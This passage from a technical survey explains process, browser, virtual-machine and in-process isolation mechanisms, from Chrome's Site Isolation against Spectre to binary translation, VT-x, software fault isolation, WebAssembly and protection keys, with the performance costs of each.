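Microsoft later reversed part of the decision. Display drivers in Windows XP ran entirely in the kernel, and Microsoft's *Windows Vista Display Driver Model* says that a single problem in one often forced a reboot. Vista, released to consumers in 2007, moved much of the display driver and all of the printer driver back into user mode. Zero Day Initiative (2019), a programme that buys reports of security flaws, points out that the graphics code still in the kernel then had to deal with printer drivers that an attacker could control, and that this new interface gave attackers another way in.

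The window manager and GDI stayed in the kernel, but Windows 10 can block a process from making some or all Win32k calls. Chrome and Edge use this to keep the processes that handle web pages from reaching most of that code.

### Spectre

Chrome had run web pages in sandboxed renderer processes since its launch in 2008. This protected the computer but did little to protect pages from one another. A web page often contains frames from other sites, such as adverts or payment forms, and these ran in the same renderer as the page itself. Only the browser's own code stopped one site's scripts from reading another site's data.

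In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) counted 94 bugs in that code, reported between 2014 and 2018, that let one site read another's pages. Google had begun work on separate processes to contain such bugs well before January 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that needs no bug in the browser.

Suppose an attacker's script reads items from an array, and the browser first checks that each item's position is within the array. The script does this many times with valid positions, so the processor begins to predict that the check will pass. The script then tries a position far beyond the end of the array. Before the check has finished, the processor predicts that it will pass again and reads the byte at that position. By the time the check fails, the byte has left a trace in the cache, from which the script recovers it as in Meltdown.

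Unlike Meltdown, a Spectre attack inside a browser process doesn't have to get past page-table permissions, because that process can already read all the sites' data. Only a software check protects the data, and the processor guesses the check's result and runs the code that follows before the check finishes. Reis and colleagues thought chip makers were unlikely to give up this kind of guessing, because it makes processors much faster. Any system that relies only on software checks to separate untrusted programs in one address space, as Singularity did, is exposed to the same attack.

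Browser makers first tried to make the attack harder by giving scripts less precise clocks and switching off a memory-sharing feature that scripts could use to build a better one. These changes broke legitimate applications, including a web version of AutoCAD, and attackers could still build other clocks or amplify the timing difference. Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to block dangerous guesses by the processor, but this slowed some workloads by up to 15% and missed some variants of the attack.

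Google therefore decided to assume that a script could read everything in its own process, and to keep other sites' data out of that process. Mozilla reached the same conclusion for Firefox (The Hacker News, 2021).

### What Site Isolation separates

With Site Isolation, a page with frames from four other sites needs five renderer processes instead of one. A "site" is a registered domain such as example.com, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com can share a process. Separating them would have broken pages that rely on communication between subdomains, possibly up to 13.4% of page loads.

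Separate processes are not enough on their own, because a malicious page can request a file from another site as if it were an image. The browser can't display a bank statement as a picture, but the data would still reach the attacker's process, where a Spectre attack could read it. Chrome therefore checks responses before they reach the renderer and blocks other sites' web pages and common data files when it can confirm their type. It lets real images and videos through, so these remain exposed. Since 2019, the main browser process on desktops has also refused a compromised renderer's requests for another site's passwords or cookies.

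Reis and colleagues compared large groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without Site Isolation over two weeks in October 2018.

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
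| Same, when going back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Memory use rose by 9 to 13%, much less than the number of processes did, because each process did less work and tabs showing the same site could often share a process. In tests with only one page open, and so no sharing between tabs, a gaming site that needed ten processes used 89% more memory.

Page loads slowed by at most 2.25% overall, because Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the network and keeps a spare one ready. Going back to an earlier page slowed by up to 28%, since such pages often come from the cache, so there is no network wait during which to start the process. Site Isolation also puts the boundary where there is little communication. Frames from different sites could already interact in only a few ways, mostly through messages that don't make the sender wait, whereas a program under NT 3.51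 needed CSRSS for nearly everything it drew.

Google recovered some speed by removing the compiler defences and also restored the precise clocks. But building Site Isolation took five years, with about 350 people changing or adding some 450,000 lines of code. They even had to redesign the feature that finds a word on a page, because the old code assumed the whole page was in one process.

Reports of bugs that let one site read another's data fell from nine in the six months before Site Isolation launched to two in the six months after, and Site Isolation mitigated both. It does not stop attacks that leak data between processes or from the kernel, which need defences in the operating system and processor. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7909* (2026) describes a bug in Site Isolation itself, fixed in Chrome 148, that let an attacker who had taken over a renderer bypass the isolation.

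### Phones

Phones have less memory, and their operating systems close background pages to save it, so fewer processes are available to share. On Android, Google turned on Site Isolation in 2019 only for devices with at least 2 gigabytes of memory, and only for sites where the user had entered a password. Chromium's *Site Isolation* puts the memory overhead of this version at 3 to 5%. In 2021, Google extended it to sites where people sign in through another company's account, but said isolating every site was still "too costly for most Android devices", according to 9to5Google.

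Chrome now isolates all sites on desktops, but only selected sites on most Android phones. Google's *Advancing Protection in Chrome on Android* gives memory as the reason. Google offers full isolation on phones with at least 4 gigabytes of memory to people who turn on Advanced Protection, a setting for high-risk users such as journalists. In late 2025, Google was still experimenting with isolating every site on Android, according to *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025). Chrome on iPhones has no Site Isolation because it uses Apple's browser engine, WebKit, which Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* lists as not supporting it.

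Mozilla, by contrast, announced in January 2026 that Firefox for Android now had the same Site Isolation safeguards as desktop Firefox (*Firefox for Android Release Notes*, 2026). Phones had gained memory since 2019, but Google and Mozilla were building for the same phones in 2026, so Chrome's limit partly reflects Google's judgement about how much overhead its users will accept.

### Cost and a proven attack

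Microsoft removed a process boundary from Windows NT's graphics system to make a graphics-heavy program 15 to 20% faster. With Site Isolation, Google accepted 9 to 13% more memory use in Chrome in order to add a boundary. The overheads are similar in size, but people notice slow drawing sooner than memory use.

NT users felt the slowdown every time they moved a window, and Microsoft could expect to lose sales over it. Customers bore the risk of moving graphics into the kernel, mostly years later, and Microsoft's white paper mentions no attack that the old boundary had stopped. Site Isolation used more of Chrome users' memory and took Google five years to engineer. But researchers had already shown that a script could read other data in its process, and Google ran some of the sites where such an attack could do the most damage, including Gmail. Reis and colleagues say the Chrome team was willing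 to accept the memory overhead because these attacks were severe and the alternatives were weak.

Phones provide the clearest evidence that overhead matters too. Spectre also threatens Android users, and Google had already written the code for full isolation, but it held this back on Android because of the memory required. It then made an exception for people who were more likely to be attacked and had phones with more memory.

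These decisions show that a builder may accept a noticeable overhead once somebody has demonstrated an attack, and may remove a boundary even when its overhead could have been reduced. They can't show how much a demonstrated attack matters compared with overhead, because Windows and Chrome differed in both and in how much traffic crossed the boundary. The two cases also drew attention because the boundaries moved. Boundaries that stayed in place for decades get less study, and many of them may have survived because their overhead was low.

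## Virtual machines before and after processor support

Process boundaries depend on the kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel, as many did through Win32k, gets past all of them. A virtual machine's boundary is below the kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs several operating systems, called guests, on one computer and keeps them apart, and each guest runs as if it had its own computer. Cloud companies separate most of their customers this way. PC processors had no support for virtual machines until 2005, and at first that support often made virtual machines slower.

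### Trap-and-emulate

Mainframes in the 1970s ran virtual machines using trap-and-emulate. The hypervisor runs the guest's kernel in user mode, where ordinary instructions, such as adding two numbers, run directly on the processor at full speed. If the kernel tries an operation that affects the whole machine, such as switching off interrupts, the processor stops it and jumps to the hypervisor, which is called a trap. The hypervisor then emulates the instruction by marking interrupts as off in its record of the guest's virtual processor, without changing the real processor. The guest then continues from the next instruction.

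In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out what this method requires of a processor. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a university teacher's account of their result, defines a sensitive instruction as one that reads or changes state belonging to the kernel, and a privileged instruction as one that traps if a program tries it in user mode. Every sensitive instruction must be privileged, because the hypervisor can't emulate an instruction if it never gets control.

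PC processors broke this rule, for example with the instruction POPF, which loads a set of flags from memory into the processor. Any program may change the flags that record the results of arithmetic, but only the kernel may change the flag that determines whether devices can interrupt the processor. In user mode, POPF changes the arithmetic flags but leaves the interrupt flag unchanged, without causing a trap.

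Suppose a guest's kernel uses POPF to switch off interrupts before it updates a list that its interrupt routines also use. Because the hypervisor runs this kernel in user mode, the instruction neither switches off interrupts nor alerts the hypervisor. The hypervisor may then deliver an interrupt during the update, and the guest's interrupt routine will use a partly updated list. Sixteen other Pentium instructions also broke the rule.

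### Translating the guest or rewriting it

A hypervisor could avoid the problem by interpreting the guest's code, checking each instruction in software before carrying it out. But an interpreter can execute hundreds of instructions for each guest instruction, and Popek and Goldberg's definition of a hypervisor requires the processor to run the great majority of guest instructions directly.

In 1998, engineers at VMware found a faster method called binary translation. Their hypervisor reads the guest kernel's machine code just before it is due to run, up to 12 instructions at a time, and writes a safe version into a cache. Most instructions go into the cache unchanged. The translator replaces POPF and other sensitive instructions with code that updates the guest's virtual processor, and it adjusts jumps because the code has moved. Applications inside the guest need no translation, because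 they are written to run in user mode anyway.

Translation took little time. According to *The Evolution of an x86 Virtual Machine Monitor* (Agesen, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2010), starting and shutting down Windows XP meant translating about 960,000 pieces of code. At 3 microseconds each, that added about 3 seconds to a process that took a minute. Customers didn't have to port anything, but VMware had to write a translator that handled the whole x86 instruction set, including 16-bit modes that survived only for old software.

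Researchers at the University of Cambridge changed the guest instead. In Xen, their hypervisor, the guest's kernel avoids the troublesome instructions and calls the hypervisor. *Xen and the Art of Virtualization* (Barham, Dragovic and colleagues, 2003) reports 2,995 new or altered lines for Linux, or 1.36% of its code for PCs. About half of those lines were network and disk drivers. Applications ran unchanged. The Windows XP port, which required access to Microsoft's source code, had already taken 4,620 lines and was still unfinished at publication.

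A guest rewritten for Xen ran almost as fast as an unmodified system with no hypervisor. Compiling the Linux kernel took 263 seconds with no hypervisor, 271 seconds on Xen and 334 seconds on VMware Workstation. In a web server test, the same machine could serve 518 simultaneous users with no hypervisor, 514 with Xen and 150 with Workstation. The Workstation result probably exaggerates the overhead of translation, because Workstation ran on top of an ordinary operating system and passed network traffic through it. VMware also sold a faster product for servers, but its licence barred Barham and colleagues from publishing measurements of it, so they said only that Xen outperformed it too.

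### VT-x and AMD-V

Intel began selling processors with its VT-x extensions in 2005, and AMD followed with AMD-V in 2006. Both add a guest mode with its own user and kernel levels, so the guest's kernel can run at the level it was written for. POPF works on the guest's own copy of the flags, without a trap or translation.

For each virtual processor, the hypervisor keeps a control block in memory. The block holds the guest's registers and a list of events that return control to the hypervisor, such as an attempt to use a device. A special instruction loads the registers from the block and starts the guest. When one of the listed events occurs, the processor saves the guest's registers, records the reason in the block and resumes the hypervisor. This is called an exit. An exit and the return to the guest together make up a domain crossing.

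In *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization*, Adams and Agesen (2006) compared the new hardware with binary translation. Both worked at VMware, whose free VMware Player could run a guest with either method. They ran the same 64-bit guests under each method on a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 and also ran the tests with no hypervisor.

| Test | No hypervisor | Binary translation | VT-x |
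|---|---|---|---|
| System call | 242 cycles | 2,308 cycles | 246 cycles |
| Page fault | 1,093 cycles | 3,927 cycles | 11,242 cycles |
| Changing a page-table entry | 1 cycle | 391 cycles | 12,733 cycles |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 265 s | 393 s | 484 s |
| Creating and ending 40,000 processes | 6.0 s | 36.9 s | 106.4 s |

Programs that mostly computed lost only 4 or 5% under either method. Compiling Linux took 48% longer with translation and 83% longer with VT-x.

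Most of the difference came from page tables. A guest's page table maps its virtual addresses to what the guest treats as physical memory, but the hypervisor has put that memory elsewhere, and the MMU could follow only one set of tables. Hypervisors therefore built a "shadow" page table, which mapped the guest's virtual addresses directly to real memory, and pointed the MMU at that. To keep the shadow table correct, the hypervisor marked the guest's page tables read-only, so the processor trapped whenever the guest edited one.

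VT-x did not help with shadow tables, and it turned each of these traps into an exit. Leaving the guest and returning took about 4,300 cycles. In between, the hypervisor typically had to read ten fields of the control block, at 178 cycles each, and often had to decode the guest's instruction. When an instruction repeatedly edited page tables, the translator could avoid the trap by replacing that instruction with a short routine that updated the shadow table directly. Windows XP edits page-table entries more than a million times while starting and shutting down. A million edits took over 3 seconds of processor time with VT-x, compared with a tenth of a second with translation.

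Translation could be faster than trap-and-emulate even on a processor that trapped correctly. Reading the processor's clock took 2,030 cycles with trap-and-emulate but 216 when the translator put the emulation directly into the guest's code. VT-x was faster for guests that made many system calls but seldom needed the hypervisor. On Windows, the Apache web server reached 67% of its normal speed with VT-x and 53% with translation. On Linux, where Apache used many processes and so changed page tables more often, it reached 38% with VT-x and 45% with translation.

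Adams and Agesen compared a mature product with a hypervisor they had only recently written, and they expected the figures to change. The translated version was also unsafe on their test machine. VMware normally kept guests out of the hypervisor's memory with segment limits, an old x86 feature that checks each address against a boundary, but Intel's 64-bit mode no longer enforced them. The measured speeds are probably still representative, because translation performed similarly on AMD processors that did enforce the limits.

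AMD had dropped segment limits too, but restored them because it saw value in 64-bit virtual machines. Intel never restored them. Agesen, Garthwaite and colleagues explain that VMware's software therefore needed VT-x to run 64-bit guests on Intel processors, whether or not VT-x was faster. Where it had a choice, VMware kept translation as the default on early processors with hardware support.

VT-x and AMD-V made hypervisors much easier to write. KVM, which became part of Linux in 2007, relied on them from the start and never needed a translator. Xen could use them to run Windows without Microsoft's source code. However, the first processors with hardware support often ran guests more slowly than translators did.

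### Faster exits and nested page tables

Exits soon became faster. *Software Techniques for Avoiding Hardware Virtualization Exits* (Agesen, Mattson and colleagues, 2012) reports a round trip of 3,963 cycles on an Intel processor from 2005 and 784 on one from 2011. For a guest with 100,000 exits a second on a 3 GHz core, the time lost to exits falls from 13% to 2.6%, not counting the hypervisor's own work. The guest also runs slowly for a while after an exit. In one experiment, a program scanning memory took about 9,000 cycles to regain its earlier speed after an exit in which the hypervisor did nothing.

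Adams and Agesen suspected that translation might still handle page tables faster even if exits took no time, since the hypervisor would have to work out what the guest had been doing. They thought eliminating exits would help more. AMD and Intel did so in 2007 and 2008 with nested page tables, which let the MMU follow two sets of tables. The guest edits its own tables freely, and the hypervisor keeps a second set that maps the guest's "physical" addresses to real ones.

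Exits became rarer, but page walks became longer. Without a hypervisor, a TLB miss on a four-level page table takes four memory reads. In a virtual machine, the MMU starts with the guest "physical" address of the guest's top-level table, so it has to read all four levels of the nested tables to find the table's real address. A fifth read then gets the guest's entry, which holds another guest "physical" address. The MMU repeats these five reads for each of the guest's other three levels, which makes 20 reads. The last entry gives the guest "physical" address of the data, and translating that to a real address takes four more reads, for a total of 24.

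Bhargava, Serebrin and colleagues (2008), in *Accelerating Two-Dimensional Page Walks for Virtualized Systems*, give the general formula:

reads = n × m + n + m

Here n is the number of levels in the guest's tables and m is the number in the nested tables. Some newer servers can use five levels for both, which raises the maximum to 35.

Few page walks need all these reads from memory. The guest's tables occupy relatively few pages, so the MMU looks up the same upper entries repeatedly, and a small cache can hold them. In simulations by Bhargava and colleagues at AMD, a virtual machine's page walks took 3.9 to 4.6 times as long as ordinary ones without such a cache. Caching entries from both the guest's tables and the nested tables made guests 15 to 38% faster. Using 2-megabyte pages in the nested tables added another 3 to 22%, partly because it removes a level. If both the guest and the hypervisor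 use large pages, a walk needs at most 15 reads instead of 24. *Page Tables* (2020) found that with caches of this kind, a walk in a virtual machine averages 4.4 memory accesses, compared with 1.5 on an ordinary system.

Nested page tables usually improved performance. In VMware's tests, programs that use the MMU heavily ran up to 42% faster with AMD's nested tables than with shadow tables, and VMware measured gains of up to 48% with Intel's. Memory access was slower for a few programs. Agesen, Mattson and colleagues report that hardware support for page tables cut exits by as much as 90% for many workloads. By 2012, hardware support was faster than binary translation for most programs.

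VMware then reused its translator to avoid some of the remaining exits. When an instruction causes an exit, the hypervisor checks the instructions that follow for others that would also cause exits and handles them together. Some 32-bit versions of Linux, for example, update a page-table entry with two consecutive writes. On systems that still used shadow tables, handling both writes in one exit shortened a kernel compilation by 12%. A graphics test on Windows XP went from 46 million exits to 12 million and ran 50 to 80% faster, depending on the processor. VMware's change reduced r in the earlier formula, the number of crossings, after Intel had already reduced c, the cycles per crossing.

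### Devices

Nested page tables don't help a guest that constantly uses a disk or network card. Early hypervisors imitated a real device in software, so each command from the guest caused an exit. In Adams and Agesen's test, reading one value from a device took 15,826 cycles with VT-x, almost five times as long as on a machine without a hypervisor.

Xen gave guests a simpler virtual network card, with a driver that placed many requests in shared memory before calling the hypervisor. A guest sent data over a gigabit network at 897 megabits a second, the same rate as ordinary Linux. Under VMware Workstation, which emulated a common network card, the rate was 291 megabits a second. With packets a third of the usual size, Xen was 14% slower than Linux because it did extra work on each packet.

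A hypervisor can also give a guest direct control of a physical device, such as a network card. Without further protection, this would be dangerous because devices read and write memory without going through the processor's MMU. A malicious guest could tell its network card to copy an incoming packet over the hypervisor's code. Intel and AMD therefore added a second MMU for devices, the IOMMU, which checks each address a device uses against tables that the hypervisor controls. A card assigned to one guest can then reach only that guest's memory. Many cards can also appear as dozens of virtual cards, so each guest on a server can have its own.

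Even with direct access, the card still sent an interrupt whenever data arrived, and each interrupt caused exits. In 2012, researchers showed a safe way to deliver interrupts straight to the guest. Throughput rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 and reached 97 to 100% of what the machine could do without a hypervisor, even with very heavy network traffic. Intel and AMD later built similar features into their processors. Direct access also makes it harder to move a running guest to another server, and the hypervisor generally can't move a guest's memory to disk while a card might write to it.

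Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, went further with Nitro. Its earlier servers ran Xen, which relied on a privileged guest to operate the disks and network for all the other guests. That guest used processor time and memory that AWS could otherwise have rented out. From 2013, AWS gradually moved this work to add-in cards with their own processors, and in 2017 it introduced a small hypervisor based on KVM that does little besides divide up processors and memory. Brendan Gregg, then a performance engineer at Netflix, which runs on AWS, wrote that year that the remaining overhead was often below 1%. The cards are part of the trusted computing base, so Nitro moves some of the trust, as well as the work, to separate hardware.

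### Idle servers

Virtual machines spread through company data centres before processors supported them well, mainly because they saved money on servers. Firms often ran each application on its own server, since programs that share an operating system can interfere with one another's settings and compete for memory and disk access. Many of these servers sat idle most of the time. Meanwhile, each new server could handle more work than the last, as Agesen (2012) showed in *Heed the Rise of the Virtual Machines*.

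Suppose a company has ten servers that are each busy a tenth of the time, so together they do one server's worth of work. Binary translation made compiling Linux take 48% longer. If a hypervisor slowed all the company's work by that much, the work would still fit on two machines. Having eight fewer servers to buy, power and house would easily justify the slowdown. The company would also avoid most of the work of porting its applications, because each one would move together with the operating system it already ran on.

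Cloud providers built a business on this saving. Amazon began renting out virtual machines in 2006, using Xen and modified Linux guests that didn't need VT-x. In 2008 it added Windows, which ran unmodified using processor support. Hardware support thus widened the range of software that customers could bring to an existing cloud, and later reduced the overhead enough that few customers had reason to object to it.

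Isolation also mattered more in the cloud than inside a single company. Customers who share a server may be competitors or criminals, and each has full control of the operating system in their own virtual machine. A cloud company's business depended on keeping them apart. Barham and colleagues had designed Xen for users who didn't trust each other, and they wanted it to stop one guest from slowing another or reading its data.

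### What still gets through

Every guest needs memory for its own operating system, even if it runs one small program. Lightweight virtual machines, which now also run code for AI agents, reduce this overhead by leaving out most of an ordinary PC's devices. Programs that often miss the TLB still lose time to longer page walks. *Parallel Virtualized Memory Translation with Nested Elastic Cuckoo Page Tables* (Stojkovic, Skarlatos and colleagues, 2022) replaced the levels of nested tables with a design that the MMU can search in parallel, and a set of applications ran 19% faster on average. This suggests that translation still took a good deal of those programs' time.

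Bugs in the hypervisor are a more serious problem. In March 2025, Broadcom, which now owns VMware, patched three flaws that attackers had already exploited. The worst allowed a value to change after the software had checked it, as in the JPEG decoder attack on Firefox. An attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could use this flaw to run code in the host process that supported that machine, then use a second flaw to get into the hypervisor's kernel. From the kernel, an attacker can read the memory of other guests on the server unless the processor encrypts it.

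Guests can also extract data from the host without a bug in the hypervisor. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre attack on the processor's branch predictor, the circuit that predicts where a program will jump next. On the affected processors, a guest's activity can influence predictions for programs on the host, such as QEMU, which imitates devices for guests under KVM. A malicious guest can train the predictor to make QEMU briefly run code that leaves traces of QEMU's secrets in the cache.

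The attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor and could expose disk encryption keys, according to the researchers' abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering (2025). At that speed, copying a gigabyte would take about a year, but copying a 32-byte key would take one second once the attacker had found it. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists all of AMD's Zen generations as affected, along with several Intel generations, including Alder Lake and newer.

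Linux now clears the branch predictor after a guest has run and before a program such as QEMU resumes on the host. It skips this step when the kernel can handle an exit by itself. The researchers found that this selective clearing has little effect on performance in common situations. Guests that rely on QEMU for their devices should lose the most time, since they return to it most often.

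## Isolation inside one process: checked code, WebAssembly and protection keys

Processes and virtual machines isolate whole programs, but every switch between them goes through a kernel or hypervisor, which is too slow for a component called as often as an image decoder. So researchers have looked for ways to confine a component without moving it out of the program's process. The component then shares the program's page table, so another mechanism has to keep it out of the rest of the program's memory.

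### Forcing addresses into a region

Software fault isolation (SFI) confines untrusted code by adding instructions to it. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues gave each component one region of memory for its code and another for its data. All addresses in a region start with the same digits. A modified compiler added two instructions before every write whose destination it could not check in advance.

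Suppose addresses have eight decimal digits and the decoder's data region is every address starting with 27. (Real processors do the same with binary digits.) A corrupted decoder tries to write to address 64,123,456, where the browser keeps a password. The first added instruction clears the first two digits, and the second sets them to 27. The write therefore goes to 27,123,456, inside the decoder's data region. An address that already starts with 27 is unchanged. The compiler confines jumps to the code region in the same way, using that region's first two digits.

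An attacker who controls the decoder might try to skip the two added instructions by jumping straight to the write. To prevent this, Wahbe and colleagues reserved a few registers that only the added instructions can change. The write takes its address from one of these registers, which holds an address inside the region even if the code jumps straight to the write.

Before the component runs, a separate program called a verifier checks that its machine code follows these rules, so a faulty compiler can't break the isolation. The trusted computing base therefore includes the verifier but not the compiler. In Singularity and Rust, by contrast, isolation depends on large compilers being correct.

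Wahbe and colleagues tested C programs on two workstations, a DECstation and an Alpha. Confining writes and jumps slowed the programs by an average of 4.3% on each machine. Confining reads as well raised the overhead to 21.8% on the DECstation and 17.6% on the Alpha, because programs read memory far more often than they write it. Confining only writes and jumps keeps a decoder from damaging the browser's data but still lets it read passwords.

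Crossings were fast. On the 40 MHz DECstation, calling a confined component took 1.1 microseconds, or 44 cycles, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary function call. Sending a byte to another process and back through a pipe, a standard Unix channel, took 205 microseconds. Saving the integer registers raised an SFI call to 1.8 microseconds, and also saving the floating-point registers raised it to 2.8. Li and colleagues later found that these precautions took up most of the crossing time on modern processors.

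SFI therefore slows ordinary execution in order to speed up crossings. Wahbe and colleagues expressed the trade-off in a formula:

savings = (1 − r) × c − h × d

Here c is the share of time a program spends on hardware crossings, d is the share it spends in untrusted code, h is the overhead of the added instructions, and r is the time for an SFI crossing divided by the time for a hardware one.

If a program spends 10% of its time crossing and 90% in untrusted code, and h is 4.3%, SFI is faster overall if it shortens each crossing by at least 39%. If the component's reads need confining too, h is 21.8%, and SFI is slower even if its crossings take no time. The program would have to spend about 18% of its time crossing before SFI could make it faster.

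Wahbe and colleagues also tried SFI on POSTGRES, a database that let users load their own C functions, such as ones for handling map polygons. A bug in one of these functions could corrupt the whole database. Four queries from an earth-science benchmark called such functions between 61,000 and 1.4 million times. SFI slowed the queries by 1.7 to 5.7%, and they estimated that separate processes would have slowed them by 19 to 39%.

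That estimate assumed the slow pipes of the DECstation's operating system. At the same conference, Liedtke presented the L3 kernel, which could send a short message in 5 microseconds on a 50 MHz 486. If each call had needed two such messages, separate processes would have slowed the queries by only about 1 to 2%. This comparison is rough, because the machines differ and the functions also had to receive data. But much of SFI's advantage came from the slowness of the kernels most people used.

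### Native Client and WebAssembly

The 1993 method relied on instructions of a fixed length. PC instructions vary in length, and a program can jump into the middle of one, where the processor may read a different instruction that no verifier has checked. McCamant and Morrisett adapted SFI to PCs in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006). Their compiler arranged code in 16-byte blocks so that no instruction crossed a block boundary, and it forced computed jumps to land at the start of a block.

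Google used a similar arrangement in Native Client, which let web pages run compiled C programs in Chrome. On 32-bit PCs, Native Client confined memory accesses with segment limits, as VMware did. On Arm and 64-bit PCs, where it could not rely on those limits, it used SFI alone. Average overhead was less than 7% on 64-bit PCs and less than 5% on Arm. Other browser makers never adopted Native Client, and Google eventually dropped it in favour of WebAssembly, which all the major browsers supported by the end of 2017.

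WebAssembly is an instruction set for an imaginary processor. A developer compiles a C program into it, and the browser translates the result into real machine code, adding any necessary checks. WebAssembly has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address, and the program can't reach the stack that holds its return addresses. This removes many of the tricks that a Native Client verifier had to look for. The drawback is that the translator now has to be correct, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

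On 64-bit machines, the translator can leave out most bounds checks. A WebAssembly program normally refers to memory by a 32-bit offset from the start of its own region, so the offset is always below 4 gigabytes. An instruction can add a constant, which is also below 4 gigabytes, so the sum is always below 8 gigabytes.

The browser reserves 8 gigabytes of virtual addresses for the program but maps only the pages the program has asked for. Suppose a decoder has 16 megabytes of memory and a corrupted pointer sends it to position 3 billion. That address is inside the reservation, but no page is mapped there, so the MMU raises a page fault and the browser stops the decoder. The MMU looks up the page for every access anyway, so the bounds check takes no extra time. Wahbe and colleagues had used smaller unmapped "guard zones", 64 kilobytes at each end of a region, to save one instruction on some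 writes.

A reservation takes up addresses but hardly any memory. A program on a typical 64-bit PC has 128 terabytes of virtual addresses, enough for 16,384 reservations of 8 gigabytes. A browser will never need that many, but a cloud company might if it runs a small WebAssembly program for each customer request. The method doesn't work on 32-bit processors, which have only 4 gigabytes of addresses, or for WebAssembly programs that use 64-bit addresses, which the language has allowed since version 3.0 in 2025. No reservation could cover every address these programs can use, so the translator has to add code that compares each address with a limit.

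Yedidia's *Lightweight Fault Isolation* revisits the original SFI approach for 64-bit Arm processors, because cloud services need to start and switch between untrusted programs quickly.

### Sandboxed libraries in Firefox

RLBox, the framework described earlier, originally used Native Client's form of SFI, but the version Mozilla released uses WebAssembly instead. The build compiles a library to WebAssembly, translates the result back into C, and compiles that C along with the rest of Firefox. The library becomes ordinary machine code that can access only its own region of memory.

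Firefox 95, released in December 2021, confined a font library, a spell checker and a library for the Ogg media format this way. Mozilla soon did the same for Expat, which reads XML files, and a web font decoder. It could include these sandboxes on every platform at once because they needed no new processor features or operating system support.

Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues cite studies that attribute roughly 70% of critical vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, so many libraries are worth confining. Mozilla started with libraries where a slowdown would matter little. These did not include image decoders, and SFI had slowed JPEG decoding considerably in the RLBox tests. When the WebP flaw came to light in 2023, Firefox needed an emergency patch, as other browsers did.

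WebAssembly can also make crossings faster. The translator controls how the confined code uses registers and the stack, so a browser can sometimes call that code almost like an ordinary function, without saving and wiping every register. Rust calls are fast for the same reason.

### Protection keys

SFI runs checks throughout the untrusted code. With Intel's memory protection keys, the MMU does the checking instead, so the code runs at full speed. Intel introduced the keys in server processors in 2017, and AMD adopted them a few years later.

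Each page-table entry contains a 4-bit number, so every page belongs to one of 16 groups. A register on each processor core, PKRU, records whether the running code may read or write each group. The MMU checks this register along with the usual permission bits. A program can allow or block access to a group by changing the register with a single instruction, WRPKRU, without entering the kernel, editing the page table or emptying the TLB.

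For example, a web server could put its encryption keys in group 1 and everything else in group 0. It keeps access to group 1 closed except when it needs to encrypt something. Then it opens the group, calls the encryption routine and closes the group again. This stops buggy code elsewhere in the server from reading the keys by accident.

But any code in the process can run WRPKRU in user mode, so an attacker who takes over the server can use it to open group 1. Making the switch go through the kernel would prevent this, but the switch is fast because it avoids the kernel.

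Removing WRPKRU from untrusted code is hard because its three bytes can also appear by accident, for example inside a constant in an add instruction. An attacker who can redirect the program can jump to the first of those bytes, and the processor will run them as WRPKRU. XRSTOR, an instruction that restores saved processor state, can also change the protection key register.

*ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2019) showed how to make both instructions safe. Its software scans every page of code before the process may execute it, and accepts WRPKRU in only two situations. In the first, the next instruction enters the trusted component at an approved starting point, so an attacker who jumps to the WRPKRU can only run trusted code from its proper beginning. In the second, the instructions that follow check that the protected group is closed and end the program if it isn't.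 ERIM also intercepts requests to make new pages executable, since an attacker could otherwise write a new WRPKRU and run it.

Accidental copies need rewriting. If the three bytes are part of a constant in an addition, ERIM's rewriting tool can split the addition into two smaller ones. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues searched 204,370 program files from five Linux distributions and found 1,213 occurrences of the two instructions. A standard tool could disassemble 1,023 of these, and the rewriter removed or secured all 1,023. Scanning the largest of the 18 benchmark programs they measured took 17.7 milliseconds.

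They also compared the time for a simple function call under several kinds of protection on a 2.6 GHz Intel server:

| Call and return | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Function call, no protection | 5 |
| Same call with ERIM | 60 |
| Simplest system call | 152 |
| Switch of nested page tables, without leaving the guest | 332 |
| Switch of page tables by the kernel (lightweight contexts) | 6,050 |

ERIM changes the register twice per call, so each change added about 27 cycles, close to the 20 to 26 that Li and colleagues reported. In real programs, the overhead of a switch ranged from 11 to 260 cycles. The processor can't reorder memory accesses around WRPKRU, so the delay depends on what else it is doing. Rare switches may also take longer because their code is no longer in the cache.

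The team used ERIM to protect the session keys of NGINX, a popular web server that uses these keys constantly. In a test that served pages from Wikipedia, NGINX switched 615,000 times a second and handled 2.7% fewer requests, a loss of about 114 cycles per switch. In the most demanding test, with over a million switches a second, throughput fell by less than 5%. Protecting a JavaScript runtime from a database library written in C took 437 lines of code and slowed the database tests by 4.3% on average.

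Even fast switches slow a program noticeably when it makes enough of them. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues also used ERIM to guard a table of code pointers that programs update constantly. One benchmark switched 89 million times a second and took 2.4 times as long as it did with a weaker form of the same defence.

These figures leave out some of the precautions that determine the minimum crossing time. ERIM doesn't wipe registers or give the trusted component its own stack unless the developer adds code to do so, because not every program needs these precautions. ERIM's design also doesn't address side channels.

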